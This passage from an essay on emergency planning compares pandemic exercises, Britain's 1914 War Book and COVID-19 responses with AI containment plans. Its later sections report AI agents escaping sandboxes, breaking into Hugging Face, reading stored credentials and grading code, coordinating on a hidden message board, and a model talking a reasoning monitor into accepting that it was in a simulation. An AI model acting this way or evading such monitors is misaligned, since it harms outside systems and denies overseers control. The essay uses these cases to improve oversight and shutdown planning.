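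Alice therefore raised more of the questions that mattered in 2020 than Cygnus did, though far fewer people took part. A briefing paper would not have built laboratories, and Alice's scenario had only 50 cases, far fewer than a pandemic would bring. But nobody combined the two exercises to ask how Britain would slow a new disease that spread as widely as influenza.

### Crimson Contagion

The American series ran from January to August 2019 and included two tabletop exercises, a seminar and a four-day functional exercise, which resembles a command-post exercise. HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020) lists 19 federal departments and agencies, 12 states and 87 hospitals among the participants in the final exercise. In the scenario, tourists carried a new influenza virus out of China. The exercise began at the point in the scenario 47 days after the first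 American case, with forecasts of 110 million illnesses and 586,000 deaths.

The health department was supposed to lead the response but had no power to assign tasks to other departments. It estimated that it would immediately need more than $10 billion in additional funding. American factories could not make enough masks, needles or vaccines, and other countries would be competing for the same imports.

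Working from real operations centers exposed other faults. The health department and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) used different information systems and both sent briefings to the White House, so people were unsure which agency's information was official. States that got no acknowledgment of their supply requests sent them again, which added to the backlog. Federal health officials lacked contact details for many of the state press officers they needed to reach.

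HuffPost, summarizing a *New York Times* investigation, reported that the administration had done little about many of the exercise's lessons. The administration had much less time to act than Britain did. Robert Kadlec, who directed the exercise, signed the covering message of its report on 9 December 2019, and the United States confirmed its first coronavirus case on 20 January 2020. The five months after the exercise were too short to build a mask industry.

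Some of the other problems needed only a decision. Participants had been unsure whether the Stafford Act, the main disaster-relief law, covered a pandemic. Government lawyers could have settled that question in the autumn of 2019. Instead, it stayed open until President Trump invoked the act on 13 March 2020, more than seven weeks after the first US case. Officials could also have drafted a funding request in advance. Congress provided $8.3 billion in early March.

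### Why the findings went nowhere

Officials kept all three reports from people who could have used them. The Local Government Association, which represents English and Welsh councils, saw the Cygnus findings only after a lawsuit in 2020. According to City AM's *Government ran secret coronavirus outbreak exercise five years ago*, Public Health England had refused to release details of Alice on national security grounds. The American report carried instructions to keep it in a locked container, and the health department released it in September 2020 after a freedom-of-information request.

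In PoliticsHome's *Ministers were warned NHS would be stretched to ‘breaking point’ by pandemic*, a former senior government source gave a simpler reason for withholding the Cygnus findings: "frankly it would terrify people". Participants may also speak more openly if they expect their mistakes to stay private. But councils had to plan for the same pandemic, and the association's chief executive told the inquiry that knowing about quarantine would have changed local plans.

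The choice of scenario also hid faults in the plans. British planners assumed they could not stop influenza, so Cygnus started in week seven of the simulated pandemic, when it was too late to try. No UK exercise before 2020 tested mass contact tracing or a lockdown. Crimson Contagion did test school closures, but existing antiviral drugs worked against its simulated virus. Exercise designers understandably want to test the plan they have, but they should also run a scenario in which its main assumption fails.

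A British exercise on SARS in 2003 identified problems with contact tracing, protective equipment and care homes, and later exercises found the same problems again. A smaller exercise in March 2015 led to more action. It showed that English hospitals could handle one Ebola patient but would struggle with several. The health service soon set up a program for dangerous infections and commissioned four new treatment centers for airborne ones, with two beds each. This was a specific task for a single organization, whereas preparing social care for a pandemic involved many departments and councils.

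Senior people who send deputies miss the chance to learn which decisions they would face. Of the devolved governments that took part in Cygnus, Wales involved ministers as well as officials, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Exercise Cygnus*. In Ivy League, an American nuclear exercise in 1982, former secretary of state William Rogers played the president while Reagan looked on. Using a stand-in avoids revealing how the president would react, but the president gets no practice.

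### A war game with the secretary in it

Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger took part in Proud Prophet, a secret June 1983 war game that used real American war plans. The political scientist Paul Bracken, another participant, describes it in *The Second Nuclear Age* (2012). By his account, the American side tried limited nuclear strikes to persuade the Soviets to stop, but the Soviet side hit back, and the game ended in an all-out war that immediately killed half a billion people. Bracken credits the game with leading the administration to drop several ideas about fighting a limited nuclear war and to moderate its public language.

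Bracken's testimony is good evidence that the game impressed its players, but weaker evidence that it changed policy, because he published it almost 30 years later and much of the official record remains secret. Reagan had already said in April 1982 that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". Other events in 1983 also alarmed him, including a NATO exercise that some Soviet officials may have mistaken for preparations for an attack. Proud Prophet probably strengthened a change that was already under way, and it could do so quickly because someone with the power to change the plans had watched them fail.

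### Publishing results and repeating the exercise

Hallett recommends a UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years, covering everything from the first outbreak to repeated waves. Outside experts should challenge the design. After any civil emergency exercise, governments should publish the findings within three months and an action plan, naming who will do what, within six months. They could withhold material for national security reasons.

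Three years is a long gap between exercises. If officials leave at the rate of those who attended the American handover exercise in 2017, about 36% of participants will still be in their jobs when the next one starts (0.71³). Smaller exercises in between would help keep people trained, particularly new arrivals.

Exercise Pegasus, in autumn 2025, corrected some of the faults of Cygnus. The scenario was a new enterovirus from a fictional island, according to a ministerial statement reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 4th November 2025* (2025). Enteroviruses usually cause mild illness but can lead to meningitis or paralysis. Participants spent one day on the disease's emergence, one on containment and one on mitigation, so this time they had to consider stopping it. Only eight of the 42 local resilience forums, which bring together councils and emergency services, had taken part in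 Cygnus. Before Pegasus, 17 joined a preparatory tabletop exercise called Solaris. The MJ's *Pandemic pandemonium* reports that they complained there of inconsistent guidance and stretched resources.

The government has been slower to publish the results. DHSC used early findings in its March 2026 strategy but scheduled the full report for winter 2026, more than a year after the third day of the exercise. People who had to fix problems from the first three phases needed the findings sooner. Officials can reply that the exercise was not over, because they had planned a fourth phase, on recovery, for summer 2026, but the government could have published a report on each phase.

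### What AI exercises have covered

RAND has run a series of games about artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most mental work as well as people). In one, Robot Insurgency, players act as the president's senior security advisers after cyberattacks have caused deaths and damaged infrastructure. They don't know whether a foreign government or an AI system acting alone is responsible. RAND reported in 2025 that players struggled to choose a strategy without knowing who had attacked. They might need to retaliate against a foreign government, but if the attacker was a rogue AI, they might need that same government's help. They also lacked prepared ways to shut down an AI system running on many networks. Games like this can reveal questions that officials are unable to answer, though not how a real AI system would behave.

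AI companies have been rehearsing the political aftermath of a catastrophic AI event. In *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, Curi (2026) reported for Axios that top executives were preparing for the reaction. Slashdot's *AI Execs Game Out 'Political Revolt' after a Catastrophic AI Event* (2026) quotes the Axios article as naming Anthropic and OpenAI. Raw Story's *AI brass war-gaming political revolt after a ‘catastrophic’ event insiders call inevitable* (2026) reports that the event they have in mind is most likely a cyberattack that disables services such as banking or the internet. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic prepare for public backlash after catastrophic AI event* (2026) adds that AI leaders consider a major incident inevitable within 6 to 12 months.

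Rehearsing what to tell the public has some value beyond protecting the companies. The 1976 swine flu campaign suffered partly because officials had not warned the public about coincidental deaths. An AI company could avoid a similar mistake by preparing an honest explanation of what it knows and what customers should do. But executives can perform well in such an exercise even if nobody at the company can stop the model.

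A containment exercise has to involve the engineers and the real controls. OpenAI, for example, could send a top-priority alert about a harmless training job at three in the morning and time each step until the job stops. Staff would need a quick way to check whether an alert is a drill, since simulated data caused a false alarm at NORAD in 1979. Later drills could remove something the plan relies on, such as the company's messaging system, or assume the model has already copied itself to another company's computers.

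Small drills can also show how reliable a procedure is. If a company runs one a week for a year without a failure, it can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 6%, provided conditions stay the same. After a single successful drill, the same calculation rules out only failure rates above 95%. Routine drills would not show how staff would cope with a hostile AI system, however many the company ran, so it still needs larger exercises.

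When a drill fails, the company should assign the repair to a named person with a deadline and a budget, and an executive should check that it gets done. The team should then repeat the drill, because someone may report the repair complete when the job still takes an hour to stop.

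## Putting the plan into effect

To save money, Britain's Admiralty replaced its usual summer maneuvers in 1914 with a trial mobilization of the reserves, which had just ended when the crisis that led to the First World War began. The main fleet was therefore still together on the south coast on 26 July, when Prince Louis of Battenberg, the navy's professional head, ordered it not to disperse. The navy's timing was lucky, but the other departments had to rely on the War Book.

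### The War Book in July and August 1914

The Committee of Imperial Defence, which coordinated British military planning, started work on the War Book in 1911 and issued the first edition in 1912. The committee's secretary, Maurice Hankey, was responsible for the book, and officials revised it in 1913 and 1914. Each department had a chapter listing what it would do, who would tell it to start and which other departments it had to inform. Staff drafted the telegrams in advance and had proclamations ready for the king to sign, so in a crisis they would need to add little more than the date.

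In the precautionary stage, when war seemed likely, departments would recall officers from leave, guard ports and cable stations, and start checking ships entering harbor. Full mobilization and measures against the enemy belonged to the war stage.

| Date | Decision | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 28 July | Winston Churchill, the navy minister, orders the fleet to its war station | The fleet sails the next morning and passes through the Strait of Dover in the dark |
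| 29 July | The Cabinet adopts the precautionary stage | Departments send their warning telegrams that afternoon |
| 1–2 August | Churchill calls up the naval reserves, and the Cabinet approves the next day | Reservists report to their ships |
| 3 August | The prime minister agrees to mobilize the army | Mobilization orders go out on the afternoon of 4 August |
| 4 August | Britain's ultimatum to Germany expires at 11 p.m. | Departments send their war telegrams, and the government takes control of the railways |
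| 5 August | Ministers and generals meet to decide how to use the army | A British ship has already cut German telegraph cables in the Channel, and Parliament passes a law on enemy aliens in one day |
| 9 August | | The first troops of the expeditionary force embark for France |

On 29 July most of the Cabinet still opposed joining a European war, but ministers could agree to the precautionary stage because it didn't commit them to fighting and they could call it off. If the War Book had offered only full mobilization, they would probably have argued about it for several more days, as they did about the war itself.

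The telegrams could be short because the recipients already had their instructions. The one to Australia included the order "Adopt precautionary phase", which referred to a defense scheme that officials there held. On 5 August, less than four hours after the war began, gunners at the entrance to Melbourne's harbor fired on a German merchant ship that was trying to leave, and it turned back.

The War Book left the largest decisions to ministers. They had to choose how many divisions to send to France and where to send them, although the army had already worked out railway and shipping timetables. The book was also little help with the financial panic. The London Stock Exchange closed on 31 July, and the Treasury improvised a longer bank holiday and a new issue of banknotes.

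Officials who act quickly can also make mistakes. On the evening of 4 August the Foreign Office believed a false report that Germany had declared war, and sent the German ambassador a letter based on it. A junior official, Harold Nicolson, had to go to the embassy and swap it for a correct one. Much of the praise for the War Book comes from Hankey, who had an interest in its reputation, but the dates mostly support his account.

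### Three governments in early 2020

South Korea and the United States both confirmed their first COVID-19 cases on 20 January 2020. Taiwan confirmed its first a day later.

| | South Korea | Taiwan | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 3 January: lowest of four alert levels | 31 December: inspectors board flights from Wuhan; 20 January: command center opens | 21 January: CDC opens its emergency operations center; 31 January: public health emergency |
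| First test | Approved on 4 February | In use in government laboratories by 21 January | Approved on 4 February |
| First large step on equipment | 26 February: mask makers must sell half their output through public outlets | 31 January: government takes over all masks made in Taiwan | Mid-March: first bulk orders for masks and ventilators |

South Korea handled its 2015 MERS outbreak badly, and the disease infected 186 people and killed 38. At first only a government laboratory could confirm cases, and officials refused to name the hospitals where people were catching the disease. Afterwards the country changed its laws so that regulators could approve a new test in an emergency without the usual trials. It also gave contact tracers more access to payment and phone-location records, opened a round-the-clock operations center and trained more investigators.

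On 17 December 2019, about two dozen Korean specialists held a tabletop exercise in which a family returned from China with an unknown pneumonia. One official involved later told Reuters that the match with real events was luck, but that the exercise had saved time in working out how to test for the new virus. On 27 January, three days before WHO declared a public health emergency of international concern, officials met more than 20 companies at Seoul's main railway station, asked them to develop tests and promised quick approval. They approved the first test eight days after the meeting.

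Taiwan's reforms followed the 2003 SARS outbreak, which killed dozens of people there and led officials to seal off a hospital in Taipei. The government gained the power to set up a command center that could direct several ministries, and in 2004 it built a permanent operations room. In 2020 the command center opened the day before Taiwan's first confirmed COVID-19 case. The government also paid for 60 new mask production lines, and output rose from about 2 million masks a day in January to more than 10 million by the end of March.

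The United States approved its first test on the same day as South Korea, so the speed of approval doesn't explain the difference between them. American regulators had approved only the CDC's test, and many state laboratories soon found that part of it didn't work. The emergency declaration was meant to speed up testing, but it also required hospital laboratories to get special authorization for tests they had developed themselves. This slowed some laboratories down until regulators relaxed the rule on 29 February. The White House had also set aside the 2016 playbook, which would have prompted officials to ask in January whether testing was keeping up.

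Korean laboratories outside the government began using their test on about 7 February, 22 days before American regulators relaxed the rule. If infections double every three days, they grow about 160-fold in 22 days. By 17 March, South Korea had tested about 290,000 people. American laboratories had run about 60,000 tests for a population six times as large, so South Korea's testing rate per person was about 30 times as high.

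### Experience, geography and trust

By the end of 2020, COVID-19 had killed 7 people in Taiwan, about 900 in South Korea and roughly 350,000 in the United States. Plans can't explain all of that difference. Many people in Taiwan and South Korea remembered a recent outbreak and put on masks without waiting for instructions. But neither the memory of an outbreak nor a new agency seems to be enough. Canada created a national public health agency after SARS killed 44 people there. In 2020 the country still lost more than 400 people per million to COVID-19, compared with about 18 in South Korea.

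Geography probably mattered more. Taiwan is an island and South Korea's only land border is closed, so both could screen nearly all arrivals at a few ports and airports. New Zealand, which had very little experience of SARS, closed its border and had only 25 deaths in 2020. But Britain is also an island, and its death rate was among the highest in Europe. Being an island makes it easier for a government to control arrivals, but the government still has to act early.

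Public trust may also have helped, as work by Bollyky and colleagues suggests. Trust is a weaker explanation for South Korea, where surveys before the pandemic found that trust in the national government was only slightly higher than it was in the United States.

The strongest evidence for Korea's preparations comes from Daegu, a large city where the virus spread through a church in February. New cases nationwide rose above 800 a day by the end of the month. Officials tested church members and traced their contacts, and by mid-March the country had about 100 new cases a day, without a national lockdown. Border controls can't explain the decline, because the virus was already spreading inside the country. Testing and tracing don't explain all of it either, since many people in Daegu chose to stay at home.

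### OpenAI stops twice

OpenAI's two pauses in 2026 are the first well-documented cases of an AI developer putting such a plan into effect. The August announcement followed two separate events. In July, agents that the company was testing broke into Hugging Face. Then on 7 August, OpenAI concluded that an unreleased model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level for hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets the company's capability thresholds. Astra played no part in the break-in. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a model at that level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

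The framework committed the company to pausing development at that threshold. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had never before paused any development over safety. The company halted reinforcement learning for two weeks and stopped much of the work on Astra until that work could move to more secure computers. Smaller training runs and work on customer products continued.

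OpenAI also extended its monitoring beyond the work it considered riskiest and gave staff 30 minutes to either dismiss a critical alert or pause the activity. It estimated that the monitoring would use about 20% as much computing power as the model activity being monitored.

An incident soon tested the new arrangements. On 20 September, a research model that was supposed to work offline reached the public internet and sent questions to a chatbot while trying to complete a search task. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) gives the timeline from OpenAI's incident report. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the model kept working for about another two and a half hours until an employee ended the run manually.

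If the alert was critical, the August rule gave staff until about 45 minutes after the escape to dismiss it or pause the run. They stopped the run about two hours after that deadline. The company detected the escape much faster than the rule required, and a person responded quickly, but the company still lacked a reliable way to ensure that the model stopped once someone acknowledged an alert. The person who acknowledged this one may have assumed that the automatic stop had worked. Developers can guard against this by requiring whoever acknowledges an alert to confirm that the model has stopped.

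OpenAI's incident report, quoted in *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (IANS, 2026), says the company's safety case assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. (A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough.) The first assumption proved false and the second held. Planners using the assumption-based method would have added a third, that an alert would lead to a stop.

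The company then paused all training, evaluation and use of tools for its most capable models. It announced the pause on 25 September, five days after the escape. Work would resume once staff had confirmed that the gap was closed and done more red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. The model that escaped would not resume training, and OpenAI planned to train a replacement from scratch. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) dates the restart to 1 October, after 11 days, with training now in offline environments.

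OpenAI set out its revised safeguards on 18 November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a job now stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. Staff can also use Control Room to halt models within 35 seconds. OpenAI built Control Room to halt models if Control Room itself goes down, which is how Gruetzemacher thinks a circuit-breaker should fail.

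These changes address the most important fault in September. A 35-second stop would have saved nearly all of the two and a half hours, but only if someone had ordered it.

### How much the pauses prove

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, called the August pause a positive sign. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* reports her argument that pacing AI development should mean taking enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, rather than waiting for a fixed period. The pause at least shows that a leading developer can stop valuable work and accept the loss. OpenAI also restricted Astra before it was sure of the model's abilities, and later testing confirmed that Astra had reached the threshold. The restriction was based on a trigger written in advance, not on harm that Astra had caused.

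Critics can reply that the company acted only after its models had attacked other people's systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes earlier signs of trouble. Forlini reports that agents had been leaving one another notes for months on a message board that staff didn't know about. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) dates the two-week pause to late July. If that is right, the pause began before the Astra finding, and the break-in more likely caused it.

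OpenAI also decided what to pause, for how long, and when the work was safe. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was rewriting its framework just as a model reached one of the framework's highest thresholds. A company may have good reason to update a document that dates mostly from 2023, but outsiders can't easily tell an improvement from a convenient exception when the update is made during an emergency. Kahn concludes that the August measures were insufficient, since a model got out again about a month later.

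The September pause is better evidence that a developer will activate a plan early. As far as anyone has reported, the escape did little damage, yet OpenAI stopped far more than the run in which it happened. But the company was already under public pressure over earlier incidents, and might have responded less strongly to the same escape a year earlier. Both pauses were also short, so they provide little evidence about whether a developer would stop for six months while its competitors continued.

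In a 186-page report in August, Anthropic argued that it would not need a similar pause in work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards described there. The reasoning is sound as far as it goes, because a pause mainly gives a developer time to add protections, and a company that already has them gains less from stopping.

The argument depends on the safeguards working and on the company knowing what its models can do. Anthropic's models gained access to outside systems during tests because people had accidentally connected them to the internet. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes the August report as expressing less confidence than earlier reports in the assessment of an unreleased model, because Anthropic's most concrete tests no longer registered increases in ability.

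Within three weeks, Anthropic had itself temporarily halted some reinforcement learning, according to *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that at the end of November the company went further, delaying the start of training on its next model until at least January because of safety and security concerns. Good safeguards may make pauses rarer or shorter, but Anthropic's experience suggests that a developer needs a plan for pausing even if it trusts its safeguards.

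### Deciding when to resume

OpenAI had ended one pause before the Hugging Face break-in became public. It had withdrawn a model designed for long tasks from internal use after the model got around the limits of its sealed environment. It later restored limited access under new monitoring. To test the monitoring, staff replayed a small set of past cases in which the model had misbehaved. The new system caught considerably more of the bad actions, and staff judged the ones it missed to be minor.

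The company described this test on 20 July and disclosed the Hugging Face break-in the next day. *OpenAI has already ended an internal pause*, a post on the Alignment Forum, points out that the new safeguards had been switched off during the evaluation that led to the break-in, because it was meant to test hacking ability. Replaying old cases can show that a safeguard would have caught them, but not that it is running everywhere it should be or would catch something new.

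The same post criticizes OpenAI's condition for resuming development after a model reaches the Critical level. OpenAI is to stop development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, but it has not published that standard. A board committee reviews the decision, and it could follow every step of the procedure without outsiders learning what evidence it considered good enough. The post reports that a search of developers' policies and the research literature found many thresholds for when to act but almost nothing precise about when to start again.

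OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the September pause, proposes requiring structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It treats full safety cases as a goal the company has not yet reached. In late November, OpenAI also proposed that all leading developers show that their safeguards work before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that the proposal does not specify the first threshold or what a developer would have to do to pass.

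A hypothetical example shows how much testing is worthwhile before a restart. Suppose a repaired system has a 30% chance of still having a dangerous gap, and each team of testers would find such a gap 80% of the time. If the first team finds nothing, the chance of a gap falls to about 8% (0.06 ÷ 0.76). Suppose also that another escape would cost $1 billion, and that each extra team would delay the restart by five days, at $5 million a day. A second team has about a 6.3% chance of finding a gap the first one missed, so it would save about $63 million on average, at a cost of $25 million. If the second team also finds nothing, a third would save only about $13 million on average, which is less than the delay would cost.

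The result changes if the company counts only its own losses. If it would bear a quarter of the $1 billion, the second team saves it about $16 million, which is less than the cost of the delay, so its managers would restart after one round of tests. A second team is also worth less if it is likely to miss the same problems as the first. The company should therefore bring in outside testers and leave the final decision to someone who isn't responsible for the training schedule.

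In aviation, a government regulator decides when a grounded aircraft can fly again. American regulators grounded Boeing's 737 MAX in March 2019 after two crashes, and their own engineers and pilots checked the repairs before they let it fly again 20 months later. AI developers have no equivalent regulator, and few governments could judge a repair to an AI system today. Until they can, a developer could publish its conditions for restarting on the day it stops, before the pressure to restart builds, and let an outside reviewer report whether it has met them.

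Those conditions should cover every part of the plan that failed. The two conditions OpenAI announced in September concerned the gap in its network controls and further attacks on the system. Neither specifically required a successful test of the automatic stop, although that stop's failure had let the run continue for most of the incident. A developer can also restart in stages, as OpenAI did in August when it moved safety research to the new environments first.

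In spring 2020, South Korea set two conditions for relaxing its COVID-19 restrictions. New cases had to stay below 50 a day, and investigators had to trace the source of at least 95% of them. The second condition checked whether the monitoring could be trusted, since a low count means little if many cases have no known source. The government relaxed its rules on 6 May, and an outbreak in Seoul's nightclubs began almost immediately. On 28 May the country reported 79 new cases, and the next day officials tightened restrictions around the capital. An AI developer could set similar limits on how many times models break their security rules each week and on the share of alerts that staff can't explain, and pause again if it exceeds either limit.

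## Where AI differs from wars and pandemics

A developer that borrows a restart rule from South Korea's response to COVID-19 assumes that a runaway AI system is similar enough to an epidemic for the rule to work. Critics have disputed such comparisons since May 2023, when hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

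*There's Little Evidence for Today's AI Alarmism* (2023), from the American technology think tank ITIF, argues that AI is more like climate change, because its risks usually build up, whereas pandemics start suddenly and a bomb can go off at any time. In Project Syndicate's *The Boring Truth About AI*, the economist Amar Bhidé compares AI to technologies that developed slowly, such as the telephone and vaccines. *Today's AI Threat*, from CISAC, a security research center at Stanford, warns that comparing AI to nuclear war encourages all-or-nothing thinking. It proposes a comparison with nuclear winter instead, in which harm spreads through connected systems in ways that are hard to predict.

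*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz replies to critics of such comparisons that two cases need not be closely similar, because finding out why a nuclear policy would fail for AI is informative. That is a good reason to study the history, but anyone who wants to copy a particular practice still needs to know whether it depends on something that AI lacks.

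### A hazard that can read the plan

Unlike a virus, which can become resistant to a drug but can't find out what is in the stockpile, an AI system might find the reserve plan in its training data or on the company's network. OpenAI's agents did something similar in 2026, although they were only trying to pass a test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), some of them read the published paper and code behind the test to learn how the grading worked. Axios reports that agents also read 956 of the company's stored secrets, including credentials for its security sensors. On 8 July, OpenAI finished rebuilding the server that agents had turned into a message board, but the agents regained internet access and set up a new board the same day.

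A plan's conditions for ending containment may be the part most useful to a hostile AI system. The dormant copies that Gruetzemacher warns of could include a program that watches the news for signs that officials are becoming less vigilant.

Military planners have always had opponents who study their plans, so they test their plans against a team acting as the enemy. An AI developer can do the same with testers who have read the whole plan. It can also choose measures that work even if the AI system knows about them, and Gruetzemacher recommends relying on physical limits, such as shutdown controls that only people can operate.

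An AI model may run on the same network as the developer's plan, contact list and off switch, whereas a wartime enemy doesn't usually have access to the other side's headquarters. Keeping everything secret could also do harm, as it did when British officials hid exercise findings from the councils that needed them. The developer could instead publish who makes decisions and on what evidence, and keep passwords, sensor locations and the details of its restart checks on computers that no model can reach.

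### Minutes instead of weeks

*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) argues that the key difference between AI and nuclear technology is how fast AI spreads, and that governance must work at "software speed". During the Hugging Face break-in, one agent hesitated to run unauthorized code, and another set a six-minute deadline and told it to go ahead. OpenAI's August rule allows an hour between the first worrying sign and a pause, ten times as long as that deadline.

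Nuclear officers also had only minutes to respond, and in 1979 they ruled out a Soviet attack in about six because they had agreed beforehand which sensors to check. An AI developer can respond even faster by letting software stop a training job and having people review the decision afterwards, because staff can restart the job if the stop was unnecessary.

In the incidents so far, companies have lost more time because people reacted slowly than because the AI acted quickly. OpenAI's agents left their first note on 12 May and reached the internet on 26 May, but the alert that exposed them came on 19 July. An earlier alert, on 27 June, led on-call staff to the message board, but they decided that the test could continue. Anthropic reports that its models worked for 10 to 34 hours in each run in which they broke into outside systems. The earliest of these runs was in January, and the company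 found it in August. Both companies had time to notice, so ITIF was partly right about risks building up.

### A company in a race

An AI company that takes precautions can lose customers to a rival, whereas a government doesn't face that risk. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic were both heading for stock market listings when OpenAI slowed its work and Anthropic argued that it didn't need to. Mengesha and colleagues expect commercial pressure to defeat voluntary restraint unless someone verifies and enforces the commitments.

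Still, OpenAI did stop, and reported "great cost and delays to frontier research". The older record also includes private companies. One of them, Alyeska, planned for a hazard that its owners profited from. This discouraging case may be the closest precedent for an AI developer.

Nuclear power is a better guide for AI planning than nuclear war. Some of the works in Hatz's review recommend copying nuclear power regulators, who require operators to show that they keep certain risks below preset limits. Under such a rule, a developer and its competitors would all have to prove that their shutdown procedures work before starting a large training run.

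### Using AI to respond to AI

A disease can infect the people fighting an epidemic but not their instruments, whereas AI used to fight another AI system may share a weakness with it. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models. Gruetzemacher discusses a proposal for a "hunter/killer" AI that would track down an escaped system, and warns that such an AI would probably need to be as unconstrained as its target.

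Anthropic tested whether a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning would have caught its incidents. The monitor would have missed the most serious one. Claude Mythos 5 had argued that it was in a simulation, and the monitor accepted the argument too.

AI tools may also refuse to help. American models turned down Hugging Face's requests when it investigated the break-in, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI's AI models escaped a safety test and hacked Hugging Face*. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face instead ran GLM 5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, on its own computers and reconstructed about 17,600 events.

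Independent checks are the best safeguard, as they were for missile warnings. Two monitors that each miss 10% of dangerous actions for unrelated reasons will both miss only 1%, but that rises to 5% if the second misses half of what the first misses. A backup monitor should therefore come from another developer or work differently, for example by watching network traffic instead of the AI's reasoning.

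People can't take over all of the work that AI does. After finding the January incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that a simpler scan had flagged. At ten minutes per transcript, one person would need about 850 years of full-time work to do that review. But an engineer can stop a job without help from AI, and a developer should make sure this remains true.

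### Few cases, and little agreement about them

No full loss of control over AI has happened, so planners rely on imagined scenarios. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), by Stix and colleagues at the AI safety organization Apollo Research, found 40 such scenarios in a search of 130 works. Only 12 were concrete enough for the paper to estimate the economic damage. It classed eight of these as "bounded", and the other four ended in human extinction.

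People also disagree about the real incidents. OpenAI called the Hugging Face break-in a "warning shot". McKerchar's *When AI doesn’t know the target is real* treats the break-in and Anthropic's incidents mainly as containment failures that established security practice can prevent. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* quotes an analyst who finds it unclear whether models are escaping on their own.

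Misconfigured networks explain part of what happened. They also played a part in an incident at Meta, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), an article on the website of the Office of Rep. Lieu. They don't explain the case in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions after British government testers had deliberately given it internet access.

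Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models believed they were in a simulation. In September, Anthropic revised this diagnosis, concluding that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on. It also said it should not have made such strong claims based on what Claude said it believed.

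Loss of control may also happen gradually, which Stix and colleagues call a "creeping problem". *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) warns that people may recognize it only when containment is already difficult or impossible.

A developer can act before it knows what caused an incident. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, the day it found the first suspicious transcripts and a week before it published any diagnosis. Stopping was right whether the cause was a misconfigured network or a reckless model. A trigger should therefore be something staff can observe, such as a sealed computer contacting an outside address. The diagnosis matters more for the restart, because closing a network gap fixes a misconfiguration but doesn't make a reckless model safe.

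### Preparing before the danger is certain

Stix and colleagues argue that planning shouldn't wait for proof. They expect society to reach a "state of vulnerability", in which an AI system has, or could obtain, enough ability, access and permission to cause a loss of control if something goes wrong. They expect this because AI keeps improving and companies and governments gain by giving it more access. Either misalignment or an ordinary malfunction could then start a disaster. Since nobody can guarantee that both will be prevented forever, they think a loss of control is very likely sooner or later, and they want emergency plans that are easy to put into effect.

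The claim that a dangerous malfunction will happen "sooner or later" is weak because it assumes the yearly chance won't fall too quickly. A 1% chance every year adds up to 63% over a century, but if the chance starts at 1% and halves each year, the total never exceeds 2%. Stix and colleagues give no probabilities. Many malfunctions would also make a system less able to take control, so the chance of a dangerous one could be small.

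Preparing can still be worthwhile if a disaster is unlikely. A plan that costs $10 million a year and has a 30% chance of preventing $10 billion in damage from a disaster is worth the money if the yearly chance of that disaster is above about 1 in 300. Official assessments can leave out such risks. Mengesha and colleagues point out that Britain's national security risk assessment excludes emerging risks more than two years away.

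### Which lessons carry over

Trigger levels and stocks depend on the hazard. Planners can reuse the method of working back from the harm, but they have to measure how fast an AI incident grows and how long a shutdown takes, because figures from influenza don't apply. The supplies needed also differ, and existing institutions may have few of them. According to Mengesha and colleagues' provisional ratings, governments could improvise part of the response to a biological attack or cyberattack involving AI, but much less of the response to a loss of control.

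Lessons about ownership, authority and rehearsal depend mainly on how organizations behave. War and disease have little in common, yet American officials lost track of both Desert Crossing and the pandemic playbook. Similarly, an internal team at OpenAI saw in late May that an agent was using the message board and others were reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled the server incident in July didn't know the board existed.

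Some lessons from wars and pandemics apply to AI only in part. Every organization needs a deputy who can give the order, but the time available to give it depends on the hazard and could be a day or ten minutes.

### Auditing an invented plan

An imaginary frontier developer has written this plan:

1. The plan applies when a model available to customers causes or threatens severe harm.
2. It takes effect when the safety team confirms that the model is out of control.
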